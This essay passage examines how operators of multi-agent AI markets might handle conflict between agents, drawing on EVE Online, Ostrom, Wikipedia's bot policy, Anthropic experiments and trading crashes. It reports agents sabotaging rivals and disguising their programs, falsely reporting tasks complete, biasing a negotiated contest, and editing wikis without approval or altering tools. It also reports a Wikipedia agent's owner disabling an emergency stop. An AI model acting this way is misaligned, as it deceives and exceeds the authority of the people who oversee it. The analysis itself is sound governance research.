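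CCP checks its own data before it bans anyone whom players have reported as a bot, because these reports vary widely in accuracy. Only 13 of the 1,103 reports that one player filed in October 2026 identified real bots (wilhelm2451, 2026, *Friday Bullet Points on Saturday About EVE Online During the Seasonal News*). Another frequent reporter was right 99 percent of the time. Easterbrook was similarly wary of complaints from competitors. He thought that when a business sues its rival, it is often safe to infer that the rival's conduct benefits consumers.

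The company has also reversed one of its own ban policies, the zero tolerance for real-life harassment and threats that it adopted in 2018. In *Capsuleer Redemption* (2020), CCP acknowledged that some outcomes had not matched its intentions, returned to judging cases individually and let players banned for lesser offences appeal. Serious harassment still brought a permanent ban. Mistaken bans can evidently last for years under an operator too, but CCP was willing to look for them.

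Wars gave CCP more trouble. Any player-run group could pay a fee to declare war on another and then attack its members, even in the game's safer regions. In 2018 the company's own data showed that activity in the attacked groups collapsed and did not recover after the war ended. Five groups declared the vast majority of wars. Kotaku reported that victims could escape only by leaving their group or quitting the game, and many did.

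These wars broke no rule and the victims weren't outsiders, so an operator following the position strictly would have let them continue, but CCP intervened. From December 2018, a group could be attacked in a declared war only if it, or another member of its alliance, owned a structure in space, such as a base. CCP's stated aim in *War Declaration Changes* (2018) was to let groups control their own exposure to war. CCP also let groups refuse gifts of structures, so that aggressors couldn't open a peaceful group to attack by giving it one.

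CCP's *War, War Sometimes Changes* (2019) reported encouraging early results. Excluding wars that both sides had agreed to, the share of wars with at least one kill on a given day had risen significantly. More new players were also joining groups in their first three days. CCP said it was only cautiously optimistic, and it had no comparison group that kept the old rules.

To handle this case, the position needs an extra condition that the operator should also act when participants suffer serious harm from a conflict they can neither refuse nor leave. EVE's players at least chose a game known for treachery, and they mostly lose game property. A small business whose customers all shop on one marketplace has less choice about being there and more to lose.

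### What conflict teaches

The remaining argument is that rivals learn from each other, and an operator who stops a conflict early never finds out what they would have learned. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes the best-known example, OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. In a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps, one team of agents was rewarded for staying hidden and the other for finding them. Neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers took another 75 million rounds to learn to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away. The researchers expected nothing further, but by round 380 million the seekers had learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders later began locking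 up the boxes too.

Someone who had stopped OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment at the first barricade would have concluded that hiders win, because seekers only later learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Conflicts among current agents can also take unexpected turns. In some of Anthropic's runs with agents fighting over a shared server, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. An operator that stepped in at the lockout would not have seen the truce. Anthropic also argues that agents need accumulated experience to develop a sense of whom to trust, and they can hardly get that experience if they never encounter deception.

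The agents in hide-and-seek could learn from conflict harmlessly, because losing a round hurt nobody. In a live market, someone bears a loss each time an agent learns this way. A deployed language model also usually carries nothing from one job to the next unless someone gives it a memory or retrains it, so leaving a conflict alone may teach it little that lasts.

Rivalry among copies of one model may also produce fewer new ideas. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, it asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other. If such agents adopt a harmful strategy, many of them will probably adopt it together, and there may be no rival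 left with a different approach to outperform them.

Rivals also discover ways to get around the rules. EVE's players found that they could enter a war that was about to expire, put up a new structure, and then use the compulsory 24-hour warning before the next war to keep their enemy from shooting at it. CCP closed the loophole once it was disrupting fights over valuable property. An operator would do better to learn of such tricks in a test environment, where it can let the agents fight for as long as they like.

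## The case for acting on complaints, in graduated steps

No operator can read every log, but agents and their owners already see much of the conduct that hurts them. Supporters of the second position would let them report it. The operator would look into each report, start with the mildest response that might work, such as a note to the reported agent's owner, and move to stronger ones if the conduct continued.

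How far a complaint should raise $p$, the probability of harm, depends on how often honest sellers also draw complaints. Suppose 2 percent of the sellers on a marketplace are cheating, and each week a cheating seller has a 40 percent chance of drawing a complaint while an honest one has a 5 percent chance. A cheating seller is then eight times as likely to draw a complaint, so the first complaint raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.14. A second complaint the next week, if it is independent of the first, raises $p$ to 0.57.

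The effective measure from the earlier example has a threshold of 0.21, so the operator should wait until the second complaint to use it. A warning is worth sending much sooner. If it prevents 5 percent of the \$10,000 harm, costs an honest seller \$10 and takes \$20 of staff time, its threshold is 30 / 510, or about 0.06. A warning also makes the next complaint more informative, because an owner whose agent broke a rule by accident will usually fix the agent once told.

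Starting with a mild measure makes less sense when the harm is large or irreversible. If the harm is \$100,000, the threshold for the effective measure is about 0.02, and one complaint is enough to justify that measure.

### What Ostrom found in villages and fisheries

The classic evidence for mild first penalties comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied communities of people who share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. Many economists expected such communities to ruin these resources unless a government or a private owner took control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared communities that had kept their resource productive, some for centuries, with others that had failed, and identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to have.

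One was graduated sanctions, under which a first offender receives a light penalty and the penalty rises with the seriousness of the offence and repetition. Another was quick and cheap dispute resolution. Farmers around Valencia, for example, take disputes over irrigation water to a court that meets outside the cathedral on Thursdays and hears both sides aloud.

Ostrom argued that people will follow a burdensome rule as long as they believe most others do too. A small fine is enough to show the offender that somebody noticed, and everyone else that offenders get caught. A heavy fine on a farmer who broke the rule once, in a desperate year, mostly produces resentment. Sometimes the rule is wrong. In one Japanese village she describes, farmers entered the common land before the opening day because they needed poles for their vegetables. The village head accepted that he had set the date too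 late, and the offenders made a donation to the school.

These patterns come from case studies of mostly small communities whose members expected to live beside one another for life. An owner whose business depends on one marketplace may be in a similar position, but the agent is not, because its owner can delete it and start a copy under another name.

Suppose each act of cheating earns an owner \$40, the operator answers the first with a warning and the second with a ban, and a new account costs \$5. The owner can cheat twice per account, collect \$80, and start again with a clean record for \$5, so the penalties never escalate. To prevent this, the operator has to track violations by owner, and either verify who the owner is or hold a deposit of more than \$80 that the owner loses if banned.

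Owners of copied agents also have an advantage that no village had. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so one well-founded complaint is a reason to check all of them, and the owner can correct them all at once by correcting their shared instructions.

Ostrom's villagers often punished one another directly, and I doubt that agents should. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes two weeks in February 2026 when 20 researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret from Ash's owner, then pressed it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it offered to reset its whole email account. The researcher approved, and Ash lost access to its mail. The team had given its agents far more freedom than the software's security advice recommends,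 so other agents may do better. Still, it seems safer to have agents report problems and let the operator choose the penalty.

### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia has had automated editors since 2002, and its volunteers have built the most complete working example of this approach. In its 2024 version, Wikipedia's bot policy for the English-language site works as follows. (The policy calls the person who runs a bot its operator. Here that person is the owner, because Wikipedia is the host.)

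1. **Approval.** The owner describes exactly what the bot will do and shows that other editors want it done. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, usually allows a short supervised trial first. A completely new task normally needs a new approval, and a bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit permission.
2. **A responsible owner.** The bot edits from its own account, which must be recognisable as automated and must identify the owner. The owner has to answer questions and repair any damage.
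3. **Complaint.** An editor who notices a minor problem writes to the owner and assumes good faith.
4. **Emergency stop.** If the problem is serious or the owner doesn't reply, the editor looks for a stop button on the bot's page. Many bots have one, though the policy does not require it.
5. **Block.** If there is no button or the matter is urgent, the editor asks an administrator to block the bot, and must tell the owner about the request. Administrators can block an unapproved bot without any of these steps.
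6. **Appeal.** The owner, or anyone who objects to an approved bot, can ask for a review on a public noticeboard. The result may be to grant or revoke approval or to add conditions.

The policy also calls for a stronger first step when a bot could do more damage. Bots with administrator powers can do much more harm than ordinary ones, so they should shut down at the first sign of a fault.

The first two steps make the later ones possible, because an editor with a complaint knows whom to write to and what the bot was supposed to do. Approval does not prevent every clash. Researchers have found approved bots that undid each other's edits for years, although they disagree about how much of this was conflict.

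### When language-model agents reached Wikipedia

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the volunteers who check every new article flagged its work as AI-generated on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built on Claude and OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model run as an agent on its owner's computer. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reported that an administrator blocked the account because it had not applied for approval.

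Editors had no built-in way to stop the agent, so they posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude. The agent fell silent. Days later the administrator asked what the agent had been for, and it replied at length on its own talk page. An editor posted the string again, without effect, and later found signs in the agent's public code that its owner had changed the program between the two attempts. An emergency stop is evidently of little use to a host if the owner can remove it.

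The agent then made its own complaint, accusing the editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", of harassment for using the string, and of attacking a private person by asking who its owner was. Because the block kept it from filing formally, it asked uninvolved editors to file on its behalf. It soon lost the right to edit even its talk page. On its blog, it accepted the block as fair but described the editors as hostile.

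A second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, edited through home internet connections that hid its origin, and it ignored warnings until an administrator blocked it. Neither account edited unusually fast. The Wikipedian points out that the old rules targeted bots that work at high speed or in high volume, and that an agent can easily keep to a human pace.

Later that month, Wikipedia's editors tightened the rule on AI text. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the old guideline only forbade generating new articles from scratch. The new one, which had overwhelming support among more than 40 editors, also bars AI-generated content from existing articles, though people may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June the site's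 co-founder, Jimmy Wales, said Wikipedia does not trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly. For this kind of agent, Wikipedia now relies more on a rule set in advance than on graduated responses.

In a larger case, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced in October 2026 that AI agents had edited its wikis without seeking approval. It believes OpenAI operated them. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes its statement at length. Almost all the edits were tests in areas that general readers don't see, and the English-language policy allows a small number of such tests without approval. But a few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

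The foundation found these agents because it started looking after reading news reports about similar incidents elsewhere, not because of a complaint. The search began about four months after the outage at the earliest. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the foundation's technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, expressed concern about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Writing to the owner first only works if the agent's account shows who the owner is.

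### Moltbook, a platform for agents

Moltbook is a discussion site whose members are AI agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, and people who run OpenClaw agents direct them to join, as Fortune (2026) reported. Within weeks it had 2.6 million registered agents, according to Shapira and colleagues. Meta has since bought it.

Schlicht told NBC News that he had left much of the daily moderation to his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, which deleted spam and hid the posts of abusive accounts. The site's early instructions limited each agent to one post every 30 minutes and required a human owner to claim the agent through a post on X.

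These rules could not work as intended, because the site did not control who its members were. In February the security company Wiz found that outsiders could get into Moltbook's database, take over agents' accounts and change their posts. Wiz also found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and the site did not limit how many agents one person could register. A penalty against one agent has little effect on an owner who has dozens more. The number of complaints is also weak evidence, since 88 complaints from 88 agents could all come from one person.

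### Victims who do not notice

Complaints can reveal only the harm that somebody notices, and a victim of exploitation may be content. Anthropic's Project Deal, the market in employees' belongings, is the clearest test of this so far.

Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and how they wanted to negotiate. Each participant's agent then had a \$100 budget and traded in the company's chat system without asking its owner to approve anything. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used the stronger model, Opus, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker model, Haiku. Participants learned which version was real only after answering a survey. In the real version, which used only Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000.

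In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, the same item sold for \$2.68 more when Opus was the seller and \$2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. Together, these effects would change an item's price by about \$5, a quarter of the \$20.05 average, depending on which side had the stronger model. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so a rule against aggressive tactics would not have helped the people who did worse.

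On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference small enough to be chance.

Anthropic did not give participants a way to complain, so nobody knows how many would have used one. The sums were also small, and people might examine the sale of a car more closely. But if bad deals draw complaints no more often than fair ones, neither a complaint nor the lack of one changes the probability of harm. Collusion raises the same problem, because customers who pay the monopoly price never see the competitive price.

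The victim's agent might notice what its owner misses. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents make decisions based on reports from four sources. One source sometimes lied, and the agents weren't warned that any might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the strongest model still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the weakest fell to 62 percent. So the agents most likely to be exploited are probably also the least likely to report it.

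An operator that cares about exploitation therefore has to look for it. Anthropic could do so because it had assigned the models at random and could compare sales of the same item. If owners disclose which model they use, a marketplace could at least compare the prices that different models get for similar goods.

### False and strategic complaints

Some agents will also mistakenly complain about harmless conduct. In Anthropic's shared-server experiment, with every model tested, agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate sabotage. Some agents disguised their programs as a rival's, so a complaint based on what the victim saw could have named the wrong agent.

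Other complaints will be strategic. A seller benefits when the operator pauses its competitor, and its agent may discover this on its own. Suppose rivals' complaints raise an honest seller's weekly chance of receiving a complaint from 5 to 30 percent, while a cheating seller's stays at 40 percent. A first complaint then raises the probability that a seller is cheating only from 0.02 to just under 0.03. The operator would need complaints in four consecutive weeks to justify even the warning.

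Requiring a deposit that is forfeited when a complaint is rejected would deter false complaints, but it would also deter honest victims with small losses. If pausing a rival is worth \$300 to a seller and a false complaint succeeds one time in five, a deposit of more than \$75 makes false complaints unprofitable. But if the operator upholds 60 percent of honest complaints and keeps the deposit on the rest, a victim who could recover less than \$50 is better off staying silent. Typical losses in Project Deal were below that threshold, so those victims would have no reason to complain.

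I think the operator should weigh each report by the owner's track record. EVE's two frequent reporters, one almost always right and the other almost always wrong, show how much difference this can make. The operator should also ask for logs instead of an agent's own account of events, because Shapira and colleagues found agents that reported tasks as complete when they were not. It should count complaints from copies of one agent as a single complaint.

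### Complaints that nobody answers

Even accurate complaints take time to investigate. An agent can write one in seconds. If a moderator needs ten minutes to check each one, 1,000 complaints a day are full-time work for 21 people. English Wikipedia has only about 800 administrators, all of them volunteers. Tracing what agents did can cost far more, and Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is spending over \$500,000 a day to review records for unintended activity by its agents.

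A channel that nobody reads is arguably worse than none, because agents and owners may wait for help instead of protecting themselves. In the vending-machine simulation Vending-Bench Arena, agents wrote to a management inbox and never got a reply. Sometimes nobody is left to complain. In May and June 2026, agents believed to be OpenAI's used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They made more than 15,000 edits, tbreak reported, and outside researchers found them.

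An operator could promise to pause the accused agent if no moderator replies to a serious complaint within an hour. That would protect victims overnight, but it would also let any seller get a rival paused by complaining when no moderator is on duty.

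## The case for changing rules and payoffs instead of stopping agents

Banning a colluding seller from a marketplace leaves the next seller with the same reason to collude. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a good result. Its practitioners conclude that when a conflict keeps recurring, the operator should change the environment that rewards it and keep the agents running. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, now includes language models among the participants these rules must account for, such as pricing agents that collude without being told to. Garra cut prices more by changing the sellers' payoffs or adding a competitor than by warning the sellers.

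A new rule costs more to write than a warning, but many markets can share it. Suppose a rule takes \$2,000 of staff time, costs honest sellers \$200 per market and prevents 80 percent of the \$10,000 harm. For a single market, its threshold is 2,200 / 8,200, or about 0.27, above the 0.21 for the effective measure in the earlier example. If ten similar markets share the rule, the staff cost falls to \$200 per market and the threshold to about 0.05.

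### Why scarce resources make agents fight

The best-known evidence that the environment matters comes from a simple game called Gathering. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two agents learn by trial and error to collect apples, which grew back after a set delay. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed its rival from the game for a while. Firing earned no reward, so an agent's only reason to fire was to have the apples to itself.

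After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired more often in versions where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for longer. They were much less aggressive where apples were plentiful.

Leibo and colleagues call such a game a sequential social dilemma. In an ordinary social dilemma, each player chooses once between cooperating and defecting. In a sequential one, it has to learn a whole course of behaviour, such as hunting down a rival. Let $R$ be an agent's total reward when both are peaceful, $P$ when both are aggressive, $T$ when it alone is aggressive and $S$ when only its rival is. The game is a dilemma if

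$$R > P, \quad R > S, \quad 2R > T + S, \quad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

Peace is then better for the pair, but an agent may still attack out of greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$). The researchers estimated these four rewards by matching agents from plentiful versions against agents from scarce ones. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering involved both motives.

An operator whose agents fight over a shared server could add capacity, or make lockouts expire after a few seconds so that attackers gain less from them. Switching to a more capable model may not help. In the apple-picking game Gathering, agents with larger neural networks fought more, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a hunting game where cooperation was the harder skill, agents with larger networks cooperated more. But these agents learned only from the games' rewards,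 while language models also have habits from earlier training, so the same change to the environment may affect them less.

### An algorithm that learns what to reward

An operator may not know which payoff to change, or by how much. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built a planner that chooses the changes by predicting how the agents will learn. They tested it on games that included a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the players' probabilities of cooperating, player 1's expected reward is $1 + 3q_2 - q_1$. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own expected reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

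The planner can add a reward or a tax of up to 3 per player. It repeats these steps:

1. **Measure welfare.** The planner adds up the players' own rewards, leaving out its bonuses and taxes. In this game the total is $V = 2 + 2q_1 + 2q_2$.
2. **Predict each player's next update.** A player's tendency to cooperate depends on one number, $\theta_i$. The player shifts it in whichever direction raises its own reward $V_i$ plus the planner's addition $V_i^p$:
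$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\,\frac{\partial (V_i + V_i^p)}{\partial \theta_i},$$
where $\eta$ sets the size of the shift.
3. **Predict welfare after those updates.** To a close approximation this is
$$V + \sum_i \Delta\theta_i\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i}.$$
4. **Adjust the incentives.** The planner changes its rewards and taxes in the direction that raises predicted welfare, minus a small charge for the total size of the incentives.
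5. **Apply them.** The players play, collect their adjusted rewards and learn, and the planner starts again.

Without a planner, each update makes a player less cooperative, because cooperating lowers its payoff by 1. If the planner adds a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating, then cooperating raises the player's payoff by 0.5, and each update makes the player more cooperative.

Baumann and colleagues ran 4,000 rounds of each game, then switched the planner off and ran 4,000 more. The table shows how likely the two players were to cooperate with each other at the end of each stage.

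| Game | Without a planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst result for both | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

So a temporary incentive is enough only when cooperation is in each player's interest once the other cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner has to stay on, but the amounts it pays or collects become small because it starts by rewarding cooperation and then switches to taxing defection. When a player cooperates 25 percent of the time, a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating averages 0.38 per round, and an equal tax on defecting averages 1.13. At 99 percent cooperation, the bonus would average 1.49 and the tax 0.02.

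The planner did worse when it had to estimate the players' rewards from their play instead of calculating them exactly. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma reached only 61 percent, with incentives more than four times as large. This version still had access to the players' internal parameters, which a host doesn't have for other people's agents. Most language models in use don't update their parameters after each round, so the prediction in step 2 doesn't apply to them directly.

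### Planners for language models, and planners that pay

Later work removes some of these limits. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) gives a rule for adjusting incentives that eventually reaches the best outcome without the agents' private information, as long as costs change smoothly with the agents' actions. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) includes the planner's payments in the social cost it minimises. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), the planner pays to improve the information that agents receive and maximises welfare minus that expense. An operator likewise has to weigh $F$ and $K$ against any harm its new rule prevents.

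*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead of equations. One model, the planner, set income tax rates for 100 simulated workers, each a language model with a biography and a wage based on US census data. The workers chose their hours, and the planner saw the results and proposed new rates for the next simulated year. With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's rates raised the researchers' measure of welfare 93 percent above its level under actual US rates. The best rates the researchers found by searching around the planner's solution raised it by 114 percent.

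The planner reached 90 percent of the best achievable welfare when it waited 128 steps between tax changes, but only 62 percent when it waited 8, even though it revised the rates about 40 times in each case. The workers needed about 120 steps to adjust, so a planner that changed the rates sooner was judging each tax by the behaviour of workers still reacting to the previous one.

### Giving prominence to sellers that cut prices

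A marketplace can change what sellers earn without paying them, because it decides which products customers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) studied two display rules in a market with the same demand formula as the two-seller pricing game. In an earlier draft, they compared the rules to Amazon's "buy box", which features one seller of a product and may bring that seller 80 percent or more of the product's sales.

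Their simpler rule shows customers only the cheapest sellers. Its effect depends on whether the sellers are already colluding, as the formula shows for a marketplace that displays one of two sellers. Consumer surplus here is what the products are worth to customers minus the price they pay.

| Sellers' conduct and display | Price | Customers per 100 who buy nothing | Consumer surplus per 100 customers |
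|---|---|---|---|
| Competing, both displayed | 1.47 | 5.7 | 71.5 |
| Competing, only the cheapest displayed | 1.00 | 1.8 | 100.5 |
| Colluding, both displayed | 1.93 | 27.0 | 32.7 |
| Colluding, only one displayed | 1.80 | 31.2 | 29.1 |

If the sellers compete, the rule drives the price down to cost and customers gain 40 percent. If they collude, the price falls by 6 percent, but more customers buy nothing because the marketplace has hidden a product that some of them preferred. The rule does make collusion a little harder to sustain. Sellers must value the next period's profit at about 50 percent of the current period's, up from about 40 percent, but those that reprice every hour easily meet that threshold.

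Johnson and colleagues then simulated two sellers that used trial-and-error pricing programs like those of Calvano and colleagues. When they applied the simple rule to all customers, prices fell by 7 percent and consumer surplus fell by about 7 percent. When the products were closer substitutes, prices fell by 8 percent and consumer surplus rose by 35 percent, because customers lost less by not seeing the other product.

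Their stronger rule makes retaliation difficult. The cheapest seller gets the display and keeps it in later periods as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set amount. A rival can then no longer punish a price cut by matching it, so cheating on the cartel stays profitable for longer. In the simulations, this rule lowered prices much further, and consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75 percent. In the published version, which has the same title, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) likewise find that large gains may require rules that use past prices and treat sellers unequally.

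The cushion can also keep out new sellers. The proof that the stronger rule defeats even extremely patient colluders relies on a large cushion. In the two-seller game it is about 1.29, so a rival could win the display only by selling far below the unit cost of 1. Even a new seller with somewhat lower costs would be shut out. A smaller cushion leaves more room for newcomers but loses the guarantee.

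False alarms also hurt consumers under this rule, because it displays only one seller. If ten sellers were competing honestly, hiding nine of them would cut consumer surplus by about 23 percent, even if the remaining seller priced at cost. A marketplace with many sellers should therefore save the stronger rule for products where it has good evidence of collusion.

A host might still decline to use either rule. Johnson and colleagues find that rules that help customers can also raise the platform's profit, depending on how the platform charges. A platform that takes a percentage of sales revenue could lose money when prices fall.

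### Contracts and mediators that agents accept themselves

Operators can let agents propose some of the rules. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents do this in four social dilemmas. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

A contract changes these payoffs through payments between the players. If both agree that a defector pays the other player 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 and its victim with 2. Cooperating now earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

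A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. It might cooperate if both players delegate, and defect if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than playing alone, and if both players delegate, each gets a payoff of 2.

Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator, the group voted, and the agents then decided whether to accept the winning proposal. On a payoff scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the six models averaged 7 with no mechanism, 59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, 70 with mediators and 80 with contracts. When the researchers simulated users abandoning the models that earned less, payoffs came close to 100 with both contracts and mediators.

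The gains from contracts were uneven. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114, more than full cooperation would have yielded, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 and GPT-4o 45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent can evidently accept a bad contract as easily as a bad price, so agents can still be exploited when they write their own rules.

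*GT-HarmBench* (2026) gives another reason to doubt contracts. Across 1,535 games and six models, agents with no mechanism reached the best outcome for the group 62 percent of the time. Contracts raised that rate by only 3 percentage points, while a mediator raised it by 31. The two studies used different games and ways of offering the rules, which may explain the difference between their results, but mediators did well in both. An operator that wants to rely on contracts should first test them with its own agents and tasks.

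Someone also has to enforce these agreements, which an operator can do by holding the payments or running the mediator. But it should refuse contracts that sellers can use to collude. In the two-seller game, a contract could fine a seller 10 for undercutting. That is more than the one-period gain of about 7.5, so the sellers could keep the monopoly price even without the threat of retaliation.

### Choosing what counts as welfare

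Planners need a correct measure of welfare, and the sum of the agents' rewards can be badly wrong. In the two-seller game, total profits are 44.6 at the competitive price and 67.4 at the monopoly price, so Baumann's planner would start rewarding collusion if it managed that game. With consumer surplus included, the totals are 116 and 100, so the competitive price is better. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) similarly objects to measuring success by the cooperation rate, because a planner can raise that rate by manipulating the agents.

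Even a planner that considers everyone's welfare has to decide how much weight to give each person. Karten and colleagues divided each worker's utility by income, which favours low earners. In another of their experiments, three workers elected the planner by majority vote. Two kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. A host that earns commissions is similarly tempted to choose a measure that suits it, and the agents under its rules have no vote.

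### Gaming the new rule

Agents also adapt to the new rules. Under simple display rules, pricing programs can take turns being the cheapest and share the profits, which is why Johnson and colleagues' stronger rule also uses past prices. *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, 2025) shows that when a platform ranks sellers by past sales and ignores what they charge elsewhere, sellers may set their prices to win exposure, and the platform can end up promoting the wrong ones.

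Agents can also bias rules they negotiate. In several of Anthropic's shared-server runs, agents fighting over which programming language to use agreed to settle it with a performance contest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers conceded and abandoned their original instructions, which ended the fight, but two of the three users would not have got what they asked for. An operator that accepts a negotiated rule should choose the measure itself, or at least check who proposed it.

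### Too slow for a fight already under way

Redesign takes time, and the agents then need time to respond. If sellers reprice every hour, the 128 steps that Karten's planner waited between changes would take more than five days. In the example with ten markets, if the harm builds up evenly over 50 periods and the new rule has no effect for the first 30, its threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.12, which is still low. If the rule has no effect for the first 45, the threshold rises to 0.40. When the whole loss happens at once, as with deleted files, a rule introduced afterward can only prevent future losses.

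An operator that pauses the agents while it writes the rule loses the main advantage of this approach, which is that the agents keep working. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes preparing the changes beforehand. When a cumulative-sum test raises an alarm, a controller identifies the agents that contributed most to it and deducts a penalty from their rewards for 25 steps. An agent that triggers two penalties within 100 seconds gets a software patch that blocks the forbidden actions. If three separate parts of the system raise alarms within 300 seconds, the controller stops the agents from learning and shows a person what caused the alarms.

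## The case for automatic halts at limits set in advance

Some conflicts do their damage before anyone can read the first alert, let alone write a new rule. Many financial regulators have concluded that people are too slow to step in when trading programs go wrong, so they require limits that software enforces automatically. The operator chooses the limits before any conflict starts. When the agents reach one, they stop, and people decide afterwards whether the halt was justified. Some AI researchers want to build the same safeguards into markets of AI agents.

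### The flash crash of May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about European debt. That afternoon, one firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over \$4 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, recounted the sale in *Crash Cart* (2010).

The algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sent more sell orders, according to CNNMoney's (2010) summary of the regulators' final report. Every program followed its instructions, but together they produced an escalation that none of their owners wanted.

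The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies dropped about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., and some shares traded for a penny. Duffy (2010), who ran the futures exchange CME, told the US Senate that the price of a futures contract there fell 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, in about half a second. The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading so that buyers could return. The Dow rebounded within minutes.

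The stock market's own circuit breaker, a rule that halts all trading after a large fall, did not trigger. It required a 10 percent fall, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges prepared with advice from trading firms. The rule also applied only until 2:30 p.m., so even a 10 percent fall later that afternoon would not have halted trading.

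### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, old code on that server kept sending orders for purchases and sales that Knight had already completed. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). It ended up with about \$3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold another \$3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than \$460 million.

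Knight had a limit of \$2 million on the account where these positions piled up, but no software enforced it. The firm relied on people to watch a screen that showed neither the limits nor any alerts and that lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not tell where they came from. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight did not act on them, according to an SEC press release (2013). Trying to fix the problem, the firm removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made them fail in the same way as the eighth.

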